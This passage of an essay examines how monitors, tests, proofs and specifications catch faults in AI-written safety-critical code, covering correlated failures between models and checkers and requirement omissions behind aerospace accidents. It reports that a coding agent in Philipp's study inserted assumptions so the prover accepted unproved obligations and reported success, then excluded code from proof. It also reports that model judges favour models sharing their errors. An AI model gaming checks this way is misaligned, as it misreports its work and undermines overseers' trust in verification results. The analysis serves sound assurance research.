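*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex guarantees safety only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An autopilot could defeat the monitor by overwriting its memory, so a monitor on the same computer also needs partitioning. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a monitor with that isolation and a sufficient check can serve as a small trusted base. A program of a few hundred lines is also a good candidate for proof. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that checks generated C monitors against their specifications.

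The fallback may be harder to prove, but checks during operation can replace its advance proof, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). In one case study, neural networks steering groups of simulated F-16s sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which covers functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards. AI-written code without the usual DO-178C evidence seems to fit that description. ASTM presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. An earlier title limited the standard to unmanned aircraft, according to a paper on the revision by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues. The run-time assurance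 components, including the monitor, must still meet whatever level the safety assessment sets, according to the AI Standards Hub.

A monitor also makes it more practical for a company to test for very low failure rates. Suppose the autopilot wrongly reaches 49° at most once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail in at most one in 100,000 of those events. If these failures are independent, the aircraft exceeds 60° at most once in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating the first rate takes 30,000 hours of testing in which the autopilot never wrongly reaches 49°, and demonstrating the second takes 300,000 simulated takeovers without a failure. One computer could run those simulations in 35 days if each took ten seconds. Testing the autopilot alone to the same standard would take 3 billion hours.

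The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A sensor that reports 20° when the aircraft is banking at 50° would mislead both the autopilot and the monitor. The simulated takeovers would also have to resemble the ones in flight.

### Limits nobody stated and functions with no fallback

A monitor enforces only the limits engineers give it. The autopilot could fly into a mountain at a gentle 15° bank without triggering the switch. Engineers can add a minimum distance to the ground and other limits, but each addition makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify.

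The wording of a limit can greatly affect which faults a monitor catches. If a monitor for the steering-fluid warning turned the lamp on after 3 seconds of uninterrupted LOW readings, it would have the same fault as the function it checks. If the limit were instead "the lamp must be on unless an OK reading has arrived within the last 3 seconds," the monitor would light the lamp despite the loose connector, even if its author had never thought of one. It would also light the lamp if the sensor failed, and some drivers would take that to mean low fluid. Stating limits in terms of what the driver needs, rather than how the function works, seems a promising way to catch unforeseen faults.

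Some functions have no safe state to fall back on. Cutting power to a steering motor is acceptable in a car whose steering wheel is mechanically linked to the wheels, because the driver can still steer with more effort, but not in a car that steers only by electrical signals. An airbag is a harder case because people can be injured if it fires needlessly or fails to fire. Supporters of limits can answer that a second, simpler controller often works where switching off does not, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that it needn't match the main controller's abilities. For the airbag, though, the simpler controller would have to make the same difficult decision, so a company might do better to keep AI-written code out of that function or verify the code in full.

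### Which tasks to give the model

A company can also limit which engineering tasks it gives to a language model. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for the SAE congress in Detroit, classifies possible uses across the whole development of safety-critical systems by how much the model does on its own, how much impact its output has and how easily people can observe what it produced. A German summary of an extended version by Thomas and Wagner calls this scheme the IAO taxonomy, after impact, autonomy and observability. They find that language models can bring substantial benefits as support tools, but are a significant source of development risk without safeguards. They think engineers can err by relying on the tools too much or by rejecting them without good reason.

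By these criteria, drafting a SCADE diagram looks like a reasonable task for a code model. A wrong diagram could do great harm, but an engineer can read and simulate it before the generator turns it into code. Choosing the limits for a monitor looks much less suitable. The possible harm is just as great, and a reviewer could easily miss an omitted limit because the only sign of it is a slightly shorter list.

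## Whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the author

A company that combines reviews, tests, proofs and monitors relies on each to catch faults that the others miss. Engineers who trust this approach expect a second model to find most of the first model's mistakes. Doubters expect it to misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way, so that both models approve a faulty program. Who is right depends on how strongly the author's errors correlate with the checker's, or one checker's misses with another's.

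### Two checkers that each miss 10%

If two checkers each miss a share p of the faults and their misses are independent, the share missed by both is p². At p = 10% that is 1%, or 10 faults in 1,000.

To allow for dependence, let A be 1 if the first checker misses a fault and 0 if it finds it, and define B the same way for the second checker. A and B each average p and have a variance of p(1 − p). Their product is 1 only if both checkers miss the fault, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of A and B is this rate minus p², and their correlation r is the covariance divided by p(1 − p). Solving for the joint miss rate gives:

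joint miss rate = p² + r p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.3, this is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, so 37 faults in 1,000 escape instead of 10. Correlation matters even more for better checkers:

| Each checker misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if r = 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 31 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 301 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second checker can catch at most 70% of the faults that the first one missed, however good both become.

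The figure of one failure in a billion hours for the monitored autopilot in the previous section came from multiplying two larger failure rates, which is valid only if r is zero. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at such low failure rates.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

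Engineers first studied this problem in N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s. Several teams write the same program separately, the computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. If the versions fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs are unlikely to fail independently even if the teams writing them never communicate. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers are chosen at random, their programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this probability equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. Independent failures would give only the square of the average, so joint failures are more frequent unless the variance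 is zero, which requires every input to be equally likely to cause a failure.

As an invented example, suppose 1% of the inputs to the steering-fluid function involve a missing reading. One programmer in ten mishandles these inputs, and every programmer handles the rest correctly. The average program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in 10,000. If their failures were independent, they would both fail on one input in a million. Joint failures are therefore a hundred times as common as they would be under independence, even though the correlation is only about 0.1.

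Voting can make a wrong result more likely. On an input that 60% of programmers get wrong, a majority of three programs is wrong 65% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to an author and a tester. Both have to work out from the requirement what the program should do, and many testers probably overlook the same cases that most authors overlook.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

By the 1980s, some companies relied on separately written programs. The Airbus A310 used two to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed for too long. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote the missile-interceptor program described earlier, without discussing it with one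 another. Every program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, when about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line and forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. When asked which parts were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest.

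Avizienis and several of his former students blamed the result on a casual development process. In their own experiment, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, so comparing faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently. They found no evidence that the other team had tested for independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed with a method close to the critics' own, did test for independence and also rejected it.

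Voting still helped. The average student program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while the average vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about 1. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra programs, but would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

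Ron and colleagues found that programs written by coding agents also fail together. On 429 inputs, at least two of the 48 programs failed, compared with 115 inputs expected if the programs failed independently. The excess was smaller than in 1986, but the faulty programs were more alike. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121, the two programs came from different agent systems.

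Voting among three agents' programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, a factor of three. For the students' programs, the factor was about 17. More than two-thirds of the possible trios of agents' programs never failed. In most of the rest, two programs made the same mistake about circles and outvoted the correct one.

### How alike language models' errors are

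The interceptor experiments used a single specification. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors across thousands of exam questions instead. They used existing multiple-choice results and measured how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
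|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will, by chance alone, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, they score 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

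Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

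Both studies may overstate how similar the models' mistakes are. Some wrong options are plausible enough to mislead anyone. When the answer key is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake, and this happens more often as models improve. Mislabelled programs caused a similar problem in the tests of AI reviewers described earlier. The models in both studies are also at least eighteen months old, and picking one of several options is a very different task from writing a controller.

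The largest study of shared failures in AI-written code found the opposite trend. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five languages, including C. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then counted how many of the remaining tests both programs in each pair failed. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they would share one failure on average by chance (6 × 5 / 30).

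About two-thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts, and the share rose to 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. The team also simulated votes among three programs and compared the gain in reliability with what independent failures would have given:

| How the three programs were chosen | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% |
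| From at least two models | 44% |
| All with the same style of prompt | 41% |
| With at least two styles of prompt | 44% |

Using a different model therefore helps much more than asking the same model to think differently. But even a mixture of the two best models for this purpose, GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-120b, did slightly worse than gpt-oss-120b alone. The mixture was right on 97% of problems, compared with 98% for gpt-oss-120b.

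Nogueira and colleagues found, contrary to Kim and Goel, that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. Weaker models tended to share simple errors, such as methods too slow for large inputs, which the strongest ones avoided. Repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed in much the same way, especially on edge cases. The study did not test the largest models, so it is unclear whether today's best code models are growing more or less alike. There is much stronger evidence that their failures are correlated. Tests on contest problems probably understate this correlation, because the problems' wording leaves little room for models to share a misreading.

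### When one model writes both the code and the tests

The warning-lamp requirement does leave room for one. Suppose a code model takes "low for 3 seconds" to mean 3 seconds of uninterrupted LOW readings. It writes the function that resets its counter at every missing reading, and then writes three tests:

- After 300 LOW readings, the lamp is on.
- After 299 LOW readings, the lamp is off.
- After 200 LOW readings, one missing reading and 200 more LOW readings, the lamp is off.

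All three tests pass, and together they can reach full coverage of the function, including MC/DC. The third covers a loose connector, but it passes only if the driver gets no warning. A reviewer who sees a test for missing readings may well conclude that somebody has thought the case through.

To see how little such a result proves, suppose a model has a 30% chance of misreading a requirement, and so does whoever writes the tests. Assume also that the tests cover the disputed case, that there is only one wrong reading, and that the code has no other faults. The formula then gives these figures:

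| Correlation between author and tester | Both misread | Tests fail | Chance of a misreading if the tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 42% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 17% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 30% |

If the tester's misreadings are independent of the author's, a pass roughly halves the chance that the code rests on a misreading. If the correlation between their misreadings is 0.6, a pass barely changes that chance, and if it is 1, the tests provide no information about the misreading. A failure is useful even when the test is wrong, because it shows the team that a requirement can be read in two ways.

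Experiments confirm that models copy faults from code into tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, asked eleven models to write tests for methods from Java projects with 233 real defects. To identify copied faults, the team counted tests that passed on the faulty code but failed on the repaired code, because most tests that pass on faulty code also pass once it is repaired. The models wrote significantly more of these tests, and fewer that exposed the fault, when shown the faulty code than when shown the repaired code.

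In one case, a Java method was meant to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same characters, even if they were different types of object. The faulty version returned "not equal" for such a pair, and a model that read it wrote a test requiring that result.

Coverage tools do not reveal such mistakes. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 AI-written tests and found 623 that failed because they expected the wrong result. A coverage tool can still count every line such a test ran before failing. These 623 mistakes were detected only because the code did not produce the results the tests expected. If the code had been based on the same misreading, the tests would have passed.

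Invalid AI-written tests often come from a misread requirement. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) sorted 100 invalid tests by cause. In 28 of them the model had expected behaviour that nobody asked for, and in another 15 it had misunderstood the description. The paper's remedy is to generate code and tests separately and keep the tests that agree with the code. This filters out isolated mistakes, but if the code and a test are based on the same misreading of the requirement, their agreement makes the wrong test look more trustworthy.

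### Separating the checker from the author

The easiest precaution is to use a model from another family for the tests or the review. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that this is worth doing, though the benefit varies widely. The pair of models whose failures were least alike achieved 59% of the gain that independent failures would have given in a vote among three, while some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing. A company would have to measure how often the models make the same mistakes on its own kind of code, since models from different suppliers may still fail in the same way.

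Hiding the code from whoever writes the tests is a direct way to reduce copying of its faults. Zhao and colleagues had a model describe what the method should do, then write tests from that description alone. This produced fewer tests that confirmed the fault and more that exposed it. Adding the description while leaving the code visible helped much less. In safety-critical work, the tester can start from the actual requirement, as DO-178C mandates, instead of inferring the intended behavior from code that may be wrong. But hiding the code cannot prevent two models from interpreting the same vague sentence in the same way.

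Hiding the author's explanation from the checker may also help. *Generation and Verification* cites research in which the description attached to a change systematically swayed automated reviewers. The model that wrote the code is also poorly placed to judge whether it needs a closer look, so the AUMOVIO assistant has a check that developers run themselves. This makes the decision to check independent of the model, but the check applies the same rules as the assistant's own, so both will miss whatever those rules omit.

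Human-written acceptance tests bring in knowledge that a code model may not apply, such as how often connectors work loose, but they don't guarantee independence either. Knight and Leveson warned in their reply that people who construct tests are likely to make the same errors as the programmers. They cited an experiment with eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. People and models also make some of the same mistakes, as when both the students in 1986 and the agents in 2026 got comparisons of angles wrong. No published study appears to measure how often human testers miss the faults that code models introduce. Even so, an engineer who decides before seeing any code what the lamp should do when the signal drops out has to think about the case that the requirement leaves open.

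A checker that works on different principles from the author has the best chance of making different mistakes. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller) extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory and shows that developing versions of a program by different methods makes them less likely to fail together. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to finding faults in a single program. It proves that repeating one method never finds more faults than independence would predict, and finds fewer whenever some faults are harder for it than others. Combining two different methods can find more than independence would predict if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other.

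Suppose half the faults in a program are slips, such as the 8-bit counter, and half are misreadings, such as the flickering sensor. A solver that checks for overflow and similar errors finds nearly all the slips and almost none of the misreadings. An engineer who writes tests from experience with trucks finds some of each. In this invented example, each misses half of all the faults, so independence would predict that any two checks together miss 25%:

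| Checks | Slips missed | Misreadings missed | All faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solver | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| One engineer | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Two solvers | 0.04% | 96% | 48% |
| Two engineers | 36% | 16% | 26% |
| A solver and an engineer | 1.2% | 39% | 20% |

A second solver adds almost nothing, but a solver and an engineer together let fewer faults through than they would if they missed faults independently. The company loses some of this advantage if the code model also writes the contract that the solver checks. Even in the best row, nearly all the faults that escape are misreadings of a requirement, which no solver will find until somebody states the requirement correctly.

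## Whether the requirements can be stated completely

Proofs and tests both check code against its stated requirements. The repaired steering-fluid function can pass both and still give no warning to a driver whose truck has a loose connector. The value of better checking therefore depends on how many dangerous faults the requirements don't cover, and on whether engineers can make the requirements complete.

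### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are considering three "overarching properties" as the basis for another way to certify software that existing standards don't fit. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, apply them to a neural network that helps an aircraft stay on the runway's centre line after landing. The FAA sponsored this work but has not adopted it as policy. The properties suit ordinary C code just as well:

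| Property | What it requires | How the warning lamp could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour is correct and complete, compared with what people need | Nobody decided what the lamp should do when readings go missing |
| Correctness | The software behaves as defined in all foreseeable operating conditions | The 8-bit counter never reaches 300 |
| Innocuity | Any part of the software that the definition doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect | A routine that nobody asked for turns the lamp off after ten minutes |

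A proof mainly establishes correctness. It can also contribute to innocuity, since the `assigns` line in the warning function's contract rules out changes to any variable it doesn't list. It cannot establish intent, because the prover checks only that the code meets the contract, not that the contract describes the intended behaviour.

### Accidents that began in the requirements

Some of the best-known evidence on failures of intent comes from Lutz (1993). *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* classified the safety-related software errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA space probes, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. In about half of them, a function was present but behaved wrongly, mainly because engineers had misunderstood or not recognised a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements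 involved a missing requirement. Other errors were omissions, often of a check that incoming data were plausible, which is similar to the flickering-sensor fault. Errors that did not affect safety more often began in the design phase.

Testers caught those errors before the software went into use. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop examined 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software went wrong in operation, nearly all of them in spacecraft, rockets, aircraft or missiles. In 40% of them, extra code could have prevented the problem, but nobody had foreseen the situation or written the requirement. Only 16% were programming errors in the traditional sense, and none came from a compiler, programming language, development tool or operating system. The percentages are rough because Prokop judged the categories with hindsight and the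 incidents are those with good public records.

Even experts can disagree about whether a fault lies in the code or in the requirements. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software failed when converting a value related to horizontal speed into an integer too small to hold it. The error shut down the processor, and the backup unit, which ran the same software, also shut down.

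The supplier had followed the unit's specification, which required the processor to stop after any such error. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements. The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off, but the engineers had kept a requirement from Ariane 4 that it continue running, so a reviewer looking for code that no requirement called for would not have flagged it.

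Prokop classifies the Ariane 5 failure as a programming error. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) quotes the board's conclusion that the cause was "specification and design errors in the software". Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, rejects both descriptions and blames the way engineers captured the requirements of the whole rocket and its environment.

A prover would not have accepted the conversion without a stated upper limit for the value. Engineers would have found the fault if they had looked up the limit for Ariane 5. If they had assumed that the Ariane 4 limit still applied, the proof would have been valid, but the rocket would still have broken up.

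The main software problem in the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, was in the requirements. The aircraft's MCAS function automatically lowers the nose when a sensor reports that the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. One of them, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), was that MCAS relied on a single sensor. On the crashed aircraft, that sensor was a badly calibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

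Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that the assumptions about the crew were wrong and did not fit the hazard's rating of "Major". That rating normally corresponds to Level C, so a wrong assumption about people can lead a company to check its software less strictly than it should. A formal proof that MCAS lowered the nose whenever its conditions were met would not have prevented the crash.

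### Conventions that a code model doesn't know

Engineers leave some requirements unstated because their colleagues already follow them. At Scania, language models wrote code that broke such requirements. Amilon and colleagues therefore drew partly on the company's internal standards to work out six principles for how software modules should interact, and turned them into 17 rules that a tool could check.

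One rule requires a module to give each static variable a value before reading it. C sets such variables to zero by default, so the warning counter would work without the `= 0` in its declaration, but Scania's engineers don't rely on this default. Another rule concerns the order of calls to other modules. For example, a module must set up a sensor before reading from it. Code can break either rule and still satisfy the contracts of its individual functions.

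Amilon and colleagues think companies may not need to spell out such rules for experienced engineers, but do need to for subcontractors, junior engineers and language models. A company that replaces experienced programmers with a code model may therefore have to write down more requirements. The 17 rules deliberately leave out anything MISRA C already covers, and the team's checker tests only some of them.

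### What a proof takes for granted

The trusted base of a proof about the warning function includes the compiler, the processor and the code that reads the sensor. The proof also assumes that no other code uses the counter while the function is changing it.

An interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause one routine and run another, can violate that last assumption. An 8-bit processor has to write a 16-bit counter in two halves. When the counter goes from 255 to 256, both halves change, so a routine that interrupts between the two writes will read either 0 or 511, depending on which half the processor writes first. If that routine controls the lamp and reads 511, it will turn the lamp on too early. The assumption is easier to defend for Scania's modules because they run one after another, but engineers elsewhere have to check it for every variable that an interrupt routine uses.

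Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested how well such assumptions hold in practice. They spent more than eight months searching for bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers, each with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct:

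| Where the bugs were | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each network read to return a whole request, and crashed when it received part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault in the tools could make an incorrect program pass |
| Specifications | 2 | A check compared the wrong variable and so was always true |

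The result supports using proof, because Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in similar systems without proofs. Engineers can also use it to decide where to test, since the bugs were at the boundary between proved code and everything else, in components of typically a few hundred lines. The team's testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

In the truck, the corresponding component is the code behind `read_fluid_sensor()`. Suppose that code repeats the last good reading when a cable breaks. If the last reading was OK, the warning function will keep receiving OK and will meet its contract even if the tank runs dry.

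### Faults in AI-written code with proofs

In a 2026 case, ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved properties of the result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test in which a Claude agent attacked the code with fuzzers. The proofs and documentation were removed first so that they would not influence the search. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the library's own Lean code.

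It did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. It also found a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The runtime calculated how much memory to reserve by adding 24 bytes to the requested size. For the largest 64-bit request, the sum wrapped around to 23, just as the 8-bit counter wraps around to 0. A 156-byte file triggered the fault.

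In the other case, described in *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) of the German security company secunet had GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 write security software in SPARK. Philipp reports that the prover confirmed all 49,280 proof obligations. Yet in a program for secure remote connections, the agent had swapped two inputs in the formula for the encryption keys. The program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, but the first encrypted message failed. Official test values for another module's larger settings showed that it encoded messages correctly only at its smallest setting.

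The prover had shown only that both modules were free of run-time errors such as overflow, and no proof obligation covered whether their results were correct. Philipp could find the mistakes because published standards define the right answers and other programs implement those standards. A team writing a steering-fluid warning usually has no independent implementation to compare it with.

Proof checkers can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean (2026) lists several independently written versions of its core checker, so a company can check an important proof with more than one. Using several checkers protects against a fault in one of them, but not against a fault in the runtime or the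 contract.

Prokop's incidents suggest that missing requirements are a bigger concern than compilers and tools. But few of those systems would have relied on a prover in place of other checks, so the incidents offer little reassurance about compilers and tools at companies that do.

### Specifications that accept wrong programs

A program can satisfy a specification that requires very little of it. The main theorem about the agents' Lean version of zlib is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. This is useful, but a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it. The Lean version also passed zlib's test suite, which gives separate evidence that it compresses data.

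Engineers can detect a weak specification by changing the program and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be missing something. Fonseca and colleagues call this negative testing. One of the three systems they studied had a feature to avoid carrying out the same request twice. They disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. The system's developers confirmed that their specification did not cover duplicate requests, but disagreed that it should. Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool that makes such changes automatically by altering conditions, blocking updates to data or removing statements.

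Suppose a code model is asked for a contract for the warning counter and writes only that the counter never exceeds 300. The table compares this with the fuller contract given earlier:

| Changed program | "Never exceeds 300" | Fuller contract |
|---|---|---|
| Always sets the counter to 0 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Uses an 8-bit counter | Accepts | Rejects |
| Adds 2 for each LOW reading, up to 300 | Accepts | Rejects |
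| Keeps the count when a reading is missing | Accepts | Rejects |

The short contract is nearly worthless because it accepts a program that never lights the lamp. The fuller one rejects all four changes, including the one in the last row, which arguably improves on the original because it would warn a driver with a loose connector. Negative testing measures how much a contract rules out, but an engineer still has to decide whether it rules out the right programs. Reading the rejected programs is a good way to do that, because the engineer can choose between two behaviours instead of interpreting an abstract line of logic.

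A model can also get a proof accepted without weakening the contract. When Philipp's agent could not prove some obligations, it inserted statements that made the prover assume them, and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent then excluded many parts of the code from the proof. Some exclusions are legitimate, so a person has to review them. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that blocks such shortcuts with automatic checks where possible, instead of instructions to the model.

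### How often specifications are wrong

People write many faulty specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks with reference specifications that people had written in Lean. They judged 80 of the specifications wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Another 13 tasks had descriptions that could reasonably be read in a way that differed from the reference specification.

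The audit also measured how well models write specifications. On 80 tasks with sound references, Sosso and colleagues counted how often a model wrote a specification and proved it equivalent to the reference in at least one of two or three runs:

| Model | Proved equivalent to the reference | Judged a reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65 (81%) | 78 (98%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 (73%) | 73 (91%) |
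| Kimi K2.5 | 44 (55%) | 63 (79%) |

The last column relies on the models' own judgment, which the researchers inspected systematically only for Claude. Most of the difference between the columns comes from specifications based on a different interpretation of the task from the reference's. In these cases, Claude's specifications in the first run were usually stricter than the reference, and GPT-5.4's were more often looser. The references often did not specify what a program should do with invalid input, and the warning-lamp requirement has the same omission.

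Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out every reasonable reading of a task. This raised its matches on the sound tasks only from 61 to 65. A team could still use such a list to see where a requirement is ambiguous, but the intended reading may be missing from it.

*Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (2025) measured how many faults model-written specifications expose. The researchers inserted 11 bugs into server software, and a language model translated the code into formal logic and wrote theorems about what the software should do. The system found counterexamples for 8 of the bugs. For the other 3, it could neither prove nor refute the relevant theorems, so a company that ignored inconclusive results would have missed them. Eleven bugs are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably, and both experiments used software unlike a vehicle controller.

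### Whether a contract is easier to review than code

Supporters of proof can reply that although a contract may be wrong, people can review it more easily than the code, and they need to review only some of the contracts. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, people supplied a trusted library of basic facts, along with contracts for only the functions that other programs call. The AI system then wrote all the internal contracts and proofs for two existing libraries in 11.4 hours, at a cost of $467. Nobody has to trust the internal contracts, because the prover checks that they support the ones people supplied.

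The Scania steering-fluid module is a harder case, with 271 lines of specification for 88 lines of C. If a model wrote the 109 lines that describe internal functions, engineers would still have to review 162 lines, nearly twice the length of the code. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay hosted by Imperial College London, argues that a full specification of a real application is often harder and longer to write than the application itself.

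A contract tends to be short when a result is easy to describe but hard to compute. For a whole compression library, one theorem states that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The steering-fluid module mostly works through a list of cases, and its contract has to list them again. Much control software is probably like this, so contracts probably won't save engineers much reading. Engineers may still find a contract easier to judge line by line, because they can read each guarantee on its own, while the effect of a line of C depends on the lines that ran before it.

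A better argument for contracts is that a company can reuse one for every new version of a module. But it has to review the contract whenever the machine changes. The Ariane engineers reused a requirement that had made sense for the previous rocket, and the old software's limits didn't fit the new flight path.

Writing a contract can also expose ambiguity, as when Scania's researchers found that programs meeting the same specification could behave differently. To finish the contract for the warning counter, somebody has to decide what happens after a reading other than LOW. They may not notice that they are making a decision, because the line that resets the counter takes seconds to write and looks reasonable. With that line, the contract is formally complete because it defines a response to every possible reading, but it is still wrong for the driver.

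### Finding what nobody wrote down

A checklist can make such a decision harder to overlook. *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues) tells engineers to confirm that the requirements define how the software responds to out-of-range values for every input, and to an expected input that doesn't arrive. For a missing input, the requirements should include how long the software waits and when it starts counting. An engineer who applied this to the fluid sensor would reach the case of missing readings within minutes. The checklist doesn't supply the right response, which depends on how the truck's cables and sensors fail.

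Realistic tests can find omissions that no checklist covers. Prokop doubts that teams can write requirements detailed enough to prevent many of the 55 incidents. In one of them, F-22 fighters had a software failure at the International Date Line in 2007, on their first overseas deployment. The team could have written a requirement about crossing the line, but simulating the actual route might have been a more practical way to find the fault. The Ariane board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the conversion error. To test the steering-fluid warning, engineers could run the software on a real controller and shake a worn connector.

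Prokop judged that only 16% of the incidents could not have been foreseen with reasonable effort, so most omissions are probably avoidable, but some will remain. Lutz and Mikulski found in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers keep discovering requirements after complex systems such as spacecraft enter service. A truck maker may first hear about the flickering sensor from a repair shop. It can then add the missing requirement and correct the function, but trucks already on the road will lack the warning until they receive the update.

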